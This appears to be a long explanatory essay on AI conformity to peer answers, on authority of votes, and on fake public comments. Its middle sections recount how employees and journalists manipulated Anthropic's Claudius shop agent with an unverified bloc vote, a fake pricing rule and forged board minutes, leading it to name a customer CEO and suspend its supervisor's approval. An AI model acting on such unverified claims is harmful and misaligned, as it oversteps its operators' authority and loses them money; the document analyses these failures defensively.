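Models also varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, four wrong assistants reversed 1.8% of Yi-1.5-34B-Chat's right answers but 83.7% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat's. More knowledgeable models, as measured by MMLU score, yielded less (a correlation of −0.64), while model size did not predict how often a model yielded. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between accuracy and yielding was −0.92.

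### Resistance and receptivity

A model that ignored its peers completely would do perfectly in a test where the peers are always wrong. It would also never learn from them. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured two rates:

- **Resistance** is the rate at which a model keeps its correct answer when peers give a wrong one.
- **Receptivity** is the rate at which a model drops its wrong answer when peers give the correct one.

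With four unanimous assistants and no special instructions, the models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity on MMLU. On SimpleQA, where they knew few of the answers, the figures were 17.8% and 94.3%.

The researchers then tried five methods in which the model answers immediately. Two came from Weng and colleagues. Empowered Persona tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert, and Reflection tells it to reconsider the question on its merits. Question Distillation tells it to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers. In Devil's Advocate, one of the four assistants gives a different wrong answer from the rest. Hussain and Nielbo's own method, Anchored Reconsideration, tells the model to change its answer only for a specific reason.

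Whether a method is worth using depends on who tends to be right when the model and its peers disagree. Suppose one side is always right, and the model is the right one in a share *m* of the disagreements. A method then changes the model's accuracy on those questions by

*m* × change in resistance + (1 − *m*) × change in receptivity

Reflection raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It therefore helps only if *m* is above 15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3), or 66%. The last column gives this break-even point for each method.

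| Method | Change in resistance, MMLU | Change in receptivity, MMLU | Model must be right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% of disagreements |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |

Question Distillation seems to offer the best tradeoff, although the estimates are too uncertain to rank the methods firmly. An agent working with weaker peers might benefit from any of the five methods except perhaps Devil's Advocate, whose effect on resistance was indistinguishable from zero. All five would make an agent less accurate when its peers are as capable as it is.

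Across the five methods and the result without any method, higher resistance tended to go with lower receptivity. On each of the three sets of questions, the six results lie close to a straight line, which explains 80% to 90% of the variation. Six points are few for fitting a line, but the same trade-off appeared when each model was examined separately, in 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and in all 23 on the other two sets.

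The trade-off makes sense because a model that must answer at once has only its own inclination and its peers' answers. An instruction can make it favour one over the other, but can't help it tell whether the peers are right. Even the advice to change only for a specific reason couldn't help with that, since the peers gave no reasons.

### When reasoning improves both

The sixth method, Reasoning-first, shows the model the same peer answers but has it work through the question step by step before answering. On MMLU as a whole, this raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, too little to distinguish from no effect.

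Reasoning helped more on questions that a model could work out for itself. In 20 of MMLU's subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, most answers follow from the question and general principles. In these subjects, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points, to 77.9%, and receptivity by 9.6 points, to 72.5%. It made no clear difference to either in the other 37 subjects, which depend more on recall.

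Deriving an answer gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers. If the derivation is correct, it can help the model keep a right answer when the group is wrong, or notice its own mistake when the group is right. On GPQA, where these models seldom reached the right answer, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10 points, much like the quick methods.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen the pattern, which makes the finding less secure. A rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so the division wasn't arbitrary. But the 95% interval for the gain in receptivity runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points, so the true gain could be very small.

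*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports a less favourable result for four smaller open models. With step-by-step reasoning, the models abandoned 36.5% of their right answers when their peers were wrong, down from 63.9%, but they also became less likely to accept corrections. They reasoned both before and after seeing the peers' answers, and their first attempt stayed in the conversation. A wrong first attempt may have given them a reason to stick to their mistake.

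### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

In Qu and colleagues' paper, models answered 2,500 questions alone and then saw answers from six simulated peers. With a mixed group of peers, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, 47.3 points more than with the mixed group. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, an increase of only 18.8 points.

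Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The peers gave no reasons, and seeing only their answer may be enough to make a model doubt its own right answer but not to help it solve a problem it got wrong. The questions the models had missed were also probably harder.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. In the mixed group used as the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was already the most popular, so the baseline itself helped models keep right answers and correct wrong ones.

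In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) later used a more neutral baseline to test the same four models and two smaller ones on questions from the same pool. When simply asked to double-check, the models lost 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones. They lost 57.4% of their right answers when six people unanimously gave a wrong answer, and corrected 55.5% of their wrong ones when the six gave the right answer. These are increases of 47.1 and 47.9 points over the baseline, so the asymmetry disappears.

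A unanimous group can still hurt a good model more than it helps, because the model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the group is right on half of those 80 and half of the other 20. At Hu and Qu's rates, the model would lose about 23 right answers and gain about 6.

### How labels change the peers' influence

A model may also weigh an answer differently depending on who gave it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions after reading that friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. By design, that answer was right half the time for each group.

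When nine experts were wrong about a short passage of text, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% when the nine were language models. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as other models. When one expert and one language model disagreed about a passage and the models changed their answer, they moved toward the expert 91% of the time.

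Favouring experts is reasonable if the label is true, since experts usually know more. The models could not have known that these experts were no more accurate than a coin toss. But anyone who can write to a shared conversation can type the word "expert", so an agent should look for some proof before giving the label much weight.

The way models respond to group membership is harder to defend. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open models questions to which seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. The models followed unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned a model to "Group Blue" and its peers to "Group Green", the rate fell to 4.2%, although the groups meant nothing.

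Labels naming the peers' model family also affected how often models followed them. Models followed peers from their own family 16.4% of the time, though the difference from unlabelled peers was not statistically significant. They followed GPT models, which were always from another family, only 6.9% of the time. If the peers are equally competent, models should instead give more weight to agreement from a different family, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

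A lone dissenter reduced conformity among Asch's volunteers but did not reliably do so among these models. When the wrong majority came from a model's own group, a correct dissenter from that group made no significant difference, and one from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. Step-by-step reasoning weakened most of these group effects and reduced conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

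### What a model still represents after it yields

A model that changes its answer may have stopped processing the facts behind the old one, or it may have changed only its output. Ni and Zou (2026) investigated this in *Silent Dissent* using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia requires identifying Spain. The peers might all say Rome, but neither Spain nor Italy appears in the conversation.

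The researchers examined four open models as the models began their second answer, using the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. For each model that had given in to its peers, they checked whether the original middle step was among the top 100 words, and ran the same check on an unrelated place of the same kind for comparison.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the original middle step appeared 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated place. The gap was 24 points in Gemma-4-E4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers hid the models' own first answers, all four showed a clear gap of 25 to 43 points, so the models were not just repeating the middle step from their earlier answers.

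Ni and Zou do not call this belief, because a model can work out "Spain" again from the question without holding a private opinion that the answer is Madrid. They also strengthened the internal signal for the original middle step, which brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in the smaller Qwen model and 19% in the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated place. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

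Asking a model why it changed its answer is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation. In BenchForm, researchers questioned two models about answers on which they had conformed to the group. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

These findings give developers reason to distrust a unanimous vote taken after a discussion, since some of the agents may have added no new judgement. Recording each agent's answer before the discussion preserves whatever independence the agents had. It is also simpler than basing the vote on the agents' internal signals, which would not fix the problem. When Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely, a vote based on internal signals was no more accurate after the first round than one based on stated answers.

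Conformity also depends on whether agents can see their own first answers during a discussion, but the direction of the effect varies by model. Hiding those answers raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B yielded to its peers from 8% to 89%, but lowered Llama's share from 90% to 71%. A conformity rate from one experiment may therefore be a poor guide to a system that keeps a different record of the conversation.

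### Whether yielding is an error

In all these experiments, a switch from a right answer to a wrong one counts as a failure, but it can be the best decision given what the model knows. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer A on a question with four options, and considers the other three equally likely. Four peers are each right 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options, and all of them choose B.

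| How the peers reached B | Chance that A is right | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked independently | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Three copied the fourth | 57% | 33% |
| They chose without regard to the truth | 80% | 7% |

The model should switch in the first case and keep its answer in the other two. But a prompt that only lists four assistants' answers looks the same in all three cases. The researchers know that their scripted peers are wrong, while the model has nothing to check their answers against.

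In the study by Hussain and Nielbo, four wrong assistants reversed 71% of the models' right answers on SimpleQA, compared with 22.8% on MMLU. But the models had answered only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. If assistants gave the right answer whenever a model was wrong, and a wrong answer whenever it was right, the models would end up right on almost nine questions in ten. A model that knows so little does very well to defer to a well-informed group, but real peers with the same gaps in their knowledge would help much less.

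However, models make clear mistakes in how they weigh agreement. When Hu and Qu removed the peers and repeated "The answer is B" six times, the models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, more than when the same words came from six numbered people. Much of what looks like conformity is therefore a response to text that asserts an answer, whoever it comes from.

In a smaller test, the researchers labelled the assertions as an unrelated random string, and two models still abandoned 52% of their right answers, even though a random string is no evidence. In another test with the same models, a single unattributed assertion changed more right answers than assertions from six differently named people did. Anyone who can insert text into an agent's context could exploit this without inventing multiple people.

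A better system would give the model a way to tell the cases in the table apart, such as a record of how the peers reached their answers and how often each had been right. Some training methods, such as those tested with the KAIROS benchmark, try to teach models to use such a record. The agent can also check the answer itself by running the code or looking up the fact. Hussain and Nielbo expect such tools to raise both resistance and receptivity but have not tested this.

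### How far the results apply to the strongest models

Most of these experiments used open models well behind the best ones available in late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in ten sentences, including one about a plain-looking soup that turned out to be surprisingly ____.

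The researchers first asked each model to complete each sentence 100 times, to learn which words it preferred. They then asked it to choose from a set of words that included two of interest, and asked again after telling it that up to ten other participants had all picked whichever of the two it chose less often.

With ten participants, the models chose the reported word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes used it themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never used but that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and there was no increase for a word that largely changed the sentence's meaning. Reporting ten participants instead of five made little difference.

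Switching between two words that both fit is hardly an error, so these figures can't be compared with the 22.8% on MMLU. They suggest, though, that strong models rarely give up a clear judgement just because a group disagrees. The strongest models also know far more of the answers on MMLU than the 23 open models did, and greater knowledge was associated with greater resistance in that study. The strongest models' rate on those questions is therefore probably well below 22.8%.

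The trade-off between resistance and receptivity should matter more on questions at the edge of a strong model's knowledge, where several answers look plausible and the model has no independent way to check them. An instruction to stand firm would still make it reject good corrections along with bad ones on these questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also warn that a few agents might lead a strong model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps. Their experiment tested only single steps, so it does not show whether the shifts would add up.

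## The office vote that an AI shopkeeper took on trust

In the conformity experiments, a reported majority could only be evidence about which answer was right. A majority in an office can also decide what happens, if the voters have the power to do so. In 2025, one employee told an AI agent called Claudius how a group of colleagues had voted, and Claudius misjudged both the strength of the evidence and the voters' power to decide.

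### How a name became a job

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius, a modified version of Anthropic's Claude model, found suppliers, set prices and took orders over the chat service Slack. Anthropic's partner, the start-up Andon Labs, built the hardware and software. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as CEO, which set Claudius's sales targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions.

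Staff voted on a name for this new agent, and an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius that everyone in their part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The same employee then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business. The project's overseers had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent they had planned for it.

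The employees were having fun, and their pranks helped Anthropic find weaknesses. Anthropic gives no tally and describes only one such vote, so it is unclear how often a model would go wrong in this way. But the episode is useful because Claudius made three mistakes that each need a different remedy.

### Three separate mistakes

Claudius had only one employee's word that thirty colleagues had voted for a name, and the employee could just as easily have said three hundred. Suppose whole departments vote as a bloc in 5% of office polls. An employee whose department did so reports it 90% of the time, and an employee whose department didn't makes the claim as a joke 10% of the time. The chance that the claim is true is then (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32%. If 30% would make the joke, which seems possible given that employees had spent months trying to trick Claudius, the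 chance falls to 14%. Claudius could easily have checked by sending everyone a ballot, since Anthropic had given it a tool for creating and reading Google forms.

Claudius also changed the question after people had answered it. Anyone who chose "Big Dawg" had not chosen "Big Mihir" or a new boss, so even if the bloc vote was genuine, it contained no votes for Mihir as CEO.

The staff also could not have appointed anyone to the office. In Anthropic's account of the first phase, employees deal with Claudius as its customers. A shop's customers don't normally appoint its manager, and here the overseers had already chosen one.

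A genuine vote would have been an excellent reason to call the agent Big Dawg. It would have been evidence of what the staff, who would be using the name, wanted. If the overseers had left the choice to the staff, it would also have been a mandate. There was no correct name, and anyone could have changed it later. But even a unanimous vote for the name would have been no reason to change who was in charge. If the staff had held a separate ballot and picked Mihir as CEO, Claudius should have passed the result to the overseers and kept working under Seymour.

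### The newsroom's invented board

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later exploited the same weakness with more convincing documents. Anthropic let the newsroom try the system for three weeks from mid-November 2025, according to Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, carried by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel, and one got the first version of Claudius to cut every price to zero by citing a fake company rule. Anthropic then installed a newer version with Seymour Cash as CEO, and for a while it turned down requests for lower prices.

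Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, gave this version a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She added the minutes of an invented board meeting and named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had voted to suspend Seymour's power to approve decisions and to temporarily stop selling for profit. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything in the machine became free again.

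Unlike a group of customers, a company's board can often suspend its chief executive, and these minutes recorded a clear decision. If they had been genuine, Claudius would have had a good reason to obey them. It needed to find out whether the board existed, and Andon Labs, which had set up the business, could have told it in one message. Studying the PDF more closely would have helped less, because anyone can generate official-looking minutes.

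Seymour added little protection. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. It also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told the Journal that Claudius may have lost track of its goals more easily because its context window, the text a model can consider at once, had filled up. An Anthropic manager added that this version had fewer guardrails than the models customers use. In its own account, Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A less crowded context might have helped Claudius keep track of its profit target, but it would not have helped Claudius determine whether the board was real.

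Making the agents harder to persuade wouldn't have been enough either. Claudius and Seymour were ready to fix the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, but dropped the plan when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The employee was right, while the bloc vote had no evidence behind it, yet the agents accepted each claim on the basis of a chat message. More stubborn agents might have rejected both, so it would have been better to check them by looking up the law and asking the department how it voted.

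### What gives a vote authority

A vote gives an agent a mandate only if it meets five conditions:

1. The voters are entitled to decide the matter.
2. They know the rules beforehand, including the deadline, the share needed to win and whether one person may vote on behalf of others.
3. They all answer the same defined question.
4. Someone other than the person reporting the result can check the tally.
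5. The result stays within the limits of what the group may decide.

The voting rule can change the winner even when everyone votes honestly, so anyone who can choose the rule after seeing the votes can choose the winner. Suppose 100 employees vote on the agent's name, with 40 for Big Dawg, 35 for Seymour Cash and 25 for Penny. If the name with the most votes wins, Big Dawg wins. If the winner needs a majority and Penny's supporters all prefer Seymour Cash to Big Dawg, Seymour Cash wins a run-off by 60 to 40.

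Political philosophers disagree about why a vote should bind the people who lost it. On procedural accounts, it binds them because everyone had an equal say. Thomas Christiano, for example, bases the authority of democracy on the public equality of citizens. Procedural accounts suit the naming vote and explain why the invented bloc matters even when the stakes are trivial. If twenty people vote and Claudius adds thirty imaginary votes, the twenty no longer have a say in the result.

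On epistemic accounts, a vote has authority at least partly because voting tends to produce good decisions. David Estlund, who defends a view of this kind, points out that a coin toss also treats everyone equally, so fairness alone does not explain why people should vote instead. A proceduralist can reply that a vote, unlike a coin toss, depends on what people want. But Estlund also thinks that an expert may know what a group should do and still have no right to give it orders.

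These accounts could lead to different advice if the overseers considered letting customers decide whether to keep Seymour as CEO. Under Seymour, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Customers would know whether the service had improved, but they would also benefit from keeping a manager who hands out refunds. An epistemic theorist might therefore advise against the vote, while a proceduralist would care more about whether customers have a claim to take part. If the overseers did let customers decide, Claudius should carry out the result and warn the overseers of any likely cost.

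Neither account justifies treating Mihir as CEO. Nobody had agreed that a vote on a name would choose a CEO, and no voter had judged whether he would be good at the job. Some philosophers argue that workers should elect their managers because managers have power over them. The staff could make that argument to Anthropic, but Claudius had no grounds to act as if Anthropic had accepted it.

### What the developers' rules say

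*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of principal, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. The text appeared in January 2026, after both episodes, and covers Anthropic's general-access models, so Claudius did not break its rules, but they are a guide to what it should have done.

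Under the constitution, how much trust a person gets depends on their role in the conversation, not the organisation they belong to. An Anthropic employee ordering a snack is therefore a user and does not speak for Anthropic. The operators are the people who set up Claudius and wrote its instructions. Customers do not gain an operator's power to replace the CEO, even if there are forty of them.

Askell and colleagues also ask for more caution toward unverified claims that would loosen Claude's limits than toward those that would make Claude more careful. Making Mihir CEO would have let a customer approve his own discounts, so Claudius should have checked the claim first. A claim that the overseers wanted fewer discounts would have needed less checking.

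Claude should treat instructions inside a document, such as the PDF or the board minutes, as information. The same goes for reports that a supervising agent receives from the agents under it. Seymour should therefore have treated Claudius's message about the board as a claim to investigate.

OpenAI's current Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, dates from October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version updates the chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.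 Claudius could have used a reported vote in this way, as evidence of what the staff wanted rather than as an order.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the earlier rules are a fair guide to how OpenAI would want a model to handle the two episodes. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, but someone with authority can delegate some of it to them. If the source of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before doing anything costly. It must also stay within the scope its user or developer agreed to, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest.

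One example in the 2025 text closely resembles the naming vote. A developer tells a shop's assistant to follow a customer's written preferences about style but to ignore anything that would change the substance of its behaviour. The customer's note asks for a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount he wants. The assistant should thank him but refuse the discount. Similarly, if the overseers had told Claudius to use whichever name won the vote, the staff would have been given power over only the name.

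Developers can also prevent an agent from making some decisions. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for goods, so a human had to approve each purchase. Anthropic could also have made the choice of CEO a setting that only the overseers could change. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but it once started negotiating a wage with an employee who had reported shoplifting. Andon Labs later opened a shop where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

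### When 40 of 50 want a file deleted

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's text have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The newsroom coup is an easy case because the board was fictitious. A case is harder when the vote may well be real and the voters have some claim to decide.

Suppose an agent looks after a shared drive for a team of 50. Lena, a team member, asks it to delete an old spreadsheet and says that 40 members want it gone. Lena is a user, so her request carries some authority of its own. If any member may delete the file, the agent doesn't need the vote. Otherwise, the authority to delete it has to come from the vote.

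Whether 40 votes are enough depends on who controls the file. If the team's manager has said that a majority decides what happens to shared files, 26 votes are enough. But if the spreadsheet belongs to the finance department, or the law requires the company to keep it, the team can't authorize its deletion even with 50 votes. In many countries, someone outside the team whose details are in a file can have a legal right to have them removed, however the team votes.

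The agent should also find out why ten people did not join the request. In a vote, each person counts once, however much they stand to lose. Suppose each of the 40 spends an extra minute a month scrolling past the file, while each of the other ten would need five hours to rebuild figures they use if it were deleted. Deleting it would save the 40 a total of 8 hours over a year but take the ten 50 hours of work. Moving it to an archive folder would save the 40 almost as much time, and the ten could still open it.

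The agent needs to be surer when a mistake would do more harm. Say it takes five minutes to check with the manager, and a wrongful deletion would waste those 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes. Checking is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below 5/3,000, or 1 in 600. The agent can't be that confident on Lena's word alone. If it archives the file instead, and undoing a mistake would take ten minutes, checking first is worthwhile only if a mistake is more likely than not.

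OpenAI's 2025 text supports the same conclusion. It lists deleting files among the side effects that a model should try to limit. In one example, a user asks to clear out old promotional emails, and in the recommended reply the model offers to archive them. So if Lena is allowed to move files, the agent should archive the spreadsheet, tell all 50 members and ask the manager to confirm the deletion.

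If the manager's rule is on record, the team's polling tool shows 40 votes for deletion and no other duty requires keeping the spreadsheet, the agent should delete it. Asking for another approval would disregard a decision the team was entitled to make. If Lena had reported that 40 members wanted to keep the spreadsheet, the agent could normally have taken her word for it, because the team could still delete it the next day.

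## Petitions and public comments as input to decisions

A majority of Lena's colleagues could decide what happened to a file only if their manager had agreed to let them. Governments often ask the public about a decision without promising to follow the majority. In the United States, a federal agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish its proposal, accept comments from anyone and consider them. The comments form a docket, and the number on each side is a popularity signal available to lobbyists, journalists and AI systems.

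### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and internet companies, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

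| Origin of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| A group the investigators could not identify | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Its aim, according to internal documents, was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. According to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021), the organisers hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers, often by offering prizes such as gift cards. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and said the people had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach.

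The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, but they criticised the organisers for ignoring red flags. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* adds that three of the firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced about a million more fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures.

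Both sides had similar numbers of fake comments, about 9.3 million against repeal and 8.5 million for it. A system that counted them all might have reported that the public was closely divided, when most of that apparent division came from fake comments funded by one lobbying budget or submitted by one teenager.

### Why a docket is not a ballot

Even 22 million genuine comments would not have obliged the FCC to do what they asked. A docket has no defined electorate or voting rule, so comments cannot give an agency a mandate, however many there are. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes that agencies must take comments into account, but this duty concerns their content. An agency must answer significant objections with reasons, and a court can send a rule back if the agency doesn't.

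The FCC went ahead with the repeal of its net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but ordered the agency to reconsider three matters, including public safety, that it had not properly addressed. A single comment in the docket is enough to raise an objection like that.

An AI system that summarises public comments can pass on arguments from anybody, but it should flag testimony from senders whose identity is in doubt. If a comment contains a sound argument, the agency should answer it, because the argument's soundness does not depend on who sent it. A comment describing the writer's own experience, such as a $6,000 quote for rewiring a house, is worthless unless both the writer and the quote are real.

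### The Southern California gas-appliance campaign

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

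GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carries a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that public records and agency staff confirm the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign but did not tell the newspaper who paid for it.

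Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several of the emails came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders and got five replies. Two people had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them.

These replies show very little about how many of the 172 disown their letters. Three do and two do not, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Even if the five who replied were typical, a standard 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

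The GovTech headline makes two further claims that nobody has proved. The article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it for these emails. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink points out that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances.

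Even if every email was genuine, the number of emails would mostly reflect how many people CiviClick contacted. The company says it reached out to more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. About one in 25 of them wrote, and they would make up roughly one in 850 of the district's residents. Their emails might still contain good arguments about cost.

A similar dispute arose around San Francisco. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the Bay Area Air District at least 85 letters about the district's plan to phase out gas water heaters. A business group had paid for the campaign. At least ten people said letters were sent in their names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

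In July the Bay Area Air District (2026) published draft amendments that would delay the rule by a year. They would also exempt low-income owners and some homes where the electrical panel or a lack of space makes the switch especially hard. The exemptions address specific difficulties, and they would be equally sensible whether ten people or ten thousand had raised those difficulties.

California responded with a law in September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), says that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the state's main laws on public participation. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would.

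The ban covers only one way of faking a comment. It would not have covered the lead generators of 2017, who mainly needed a list of names, and it would not cover CiviClick's emails if the company's denial is true. It would be more useful for an agency to check whether each named person agreed to the comment, however it was written. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill records a related objection from two civil liberties groups, which argued that the bill would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

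### Petitions that trigger a reply or a debate

On the UK Parliament's petition site, the number of signatures has a definite but limited effect. The government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers those that reach 100,000 for debate. In 2019 more than six million people signed a petition to cancel Brexit. The government replied that it would not, Parliament debated the petition, and the UK left the European Union the following January.

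The signatures gave Parliament a reason to consider the request, which it did. The signatures alone did not justify granting it, because the signers had no authority over the decision and nobody had counted the people who disagreed.

A petition with 100,100 signatures has, for practical purposes, no more support than one with 99,900. The fixed threshold of 100,000 is useful because everyone knows in advance what signatures can achieve. It also limits the harm from mistakes. A campaigner who fakes the last few thousand names wastes a few hours of Parliament's time, but if 100,000 signatures could change the law, the same fakes would do far more damage and be worth far more to a buyer.

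An AI agent that sorts requests for a council or a software company could use the same design. It might put every request with at least 500 supporters on the agenda of the next meeting and leave the decision to the people there.

### How governments sort responses with language models

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and a few receive more than 100,000 responses. Its tool Consult generates a list of common themes from the responses, and officials review the list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials see how often each theme appeared.

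*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which received about 2,200 responses. Expert reviewers checked and corrected the themes the tool had assigned. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the tool's average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1.

F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it found. If a reviewer lists cost, safety and training, and the tool lists only cost and safety, those shares are 100% and 67%, and F1 is 0.8. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so the tool agreed with a person nearly as well as another person did.

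The 0.76 may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers started from the tool's answer and might have let doubtful labels stand. A blind test avoids this by having people label the responses without seeing the tool's labels. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* includes both kinds of test for a similar system, and checks whether the system is less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics.

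Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the tool F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. It also reports that the tool agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison unfairly favours the tool, which had two chances to find a match. A third human group that matched each of the others 55% of the time could match at least one of them up to 78% of the time. The F1 scores are a better guide, and on those the tool did at least as well as the experts.

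Experts spent 22 hours checking the water results. A typical check in Scotland took 23 seconds, and at that pace the experts could have checked about 3,400 answers. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations, and officials won't review every response individually. They will still review the themes and how the tool has sorted responses into them.

### What a ranking of themes leaves out

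Makinson and colleagues call the ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations" and found that reviewers' corrections barely changed it, with themes generally moving by less than one place on average. But on the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes swapped, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer. The tool counted 318 mentions of the first theme and 277 of the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

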